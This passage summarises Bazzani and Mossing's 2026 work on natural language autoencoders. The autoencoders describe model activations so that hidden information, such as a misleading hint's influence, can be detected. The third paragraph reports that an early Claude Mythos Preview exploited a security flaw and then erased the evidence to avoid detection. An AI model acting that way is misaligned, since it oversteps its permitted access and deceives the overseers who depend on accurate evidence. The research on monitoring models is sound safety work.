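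In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal things that a model does not report. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. It had apparently picked up information that it could not state directly.

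Another of their tests comes close to testing whether a source is simulating the novice. The model answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge had to tell from the description whether the hint had caused the mistake. A similar test might show whether a chatbot that agrees with a user's false belief is following the user or is simply wrong. The judge's results improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of the changes that helped on other tests helped here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint.

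Developers already use these descriptions to check models before release. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a security flaw and then removed the evidence, the descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. This is a useful lead for an investigator, but the descriptions also contain many false claims.

To reduce these, Bazzani and Mossing had another AI model reward claims it could verify and penalise claims it could show to be false. This made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout training also made them vague and full of hedges, so the researchers did it only briefly at the end. The AI judge could check only claims about the text in front of it, so it could not confirm a description that mentioned a thief who appeared nowhere in that text.
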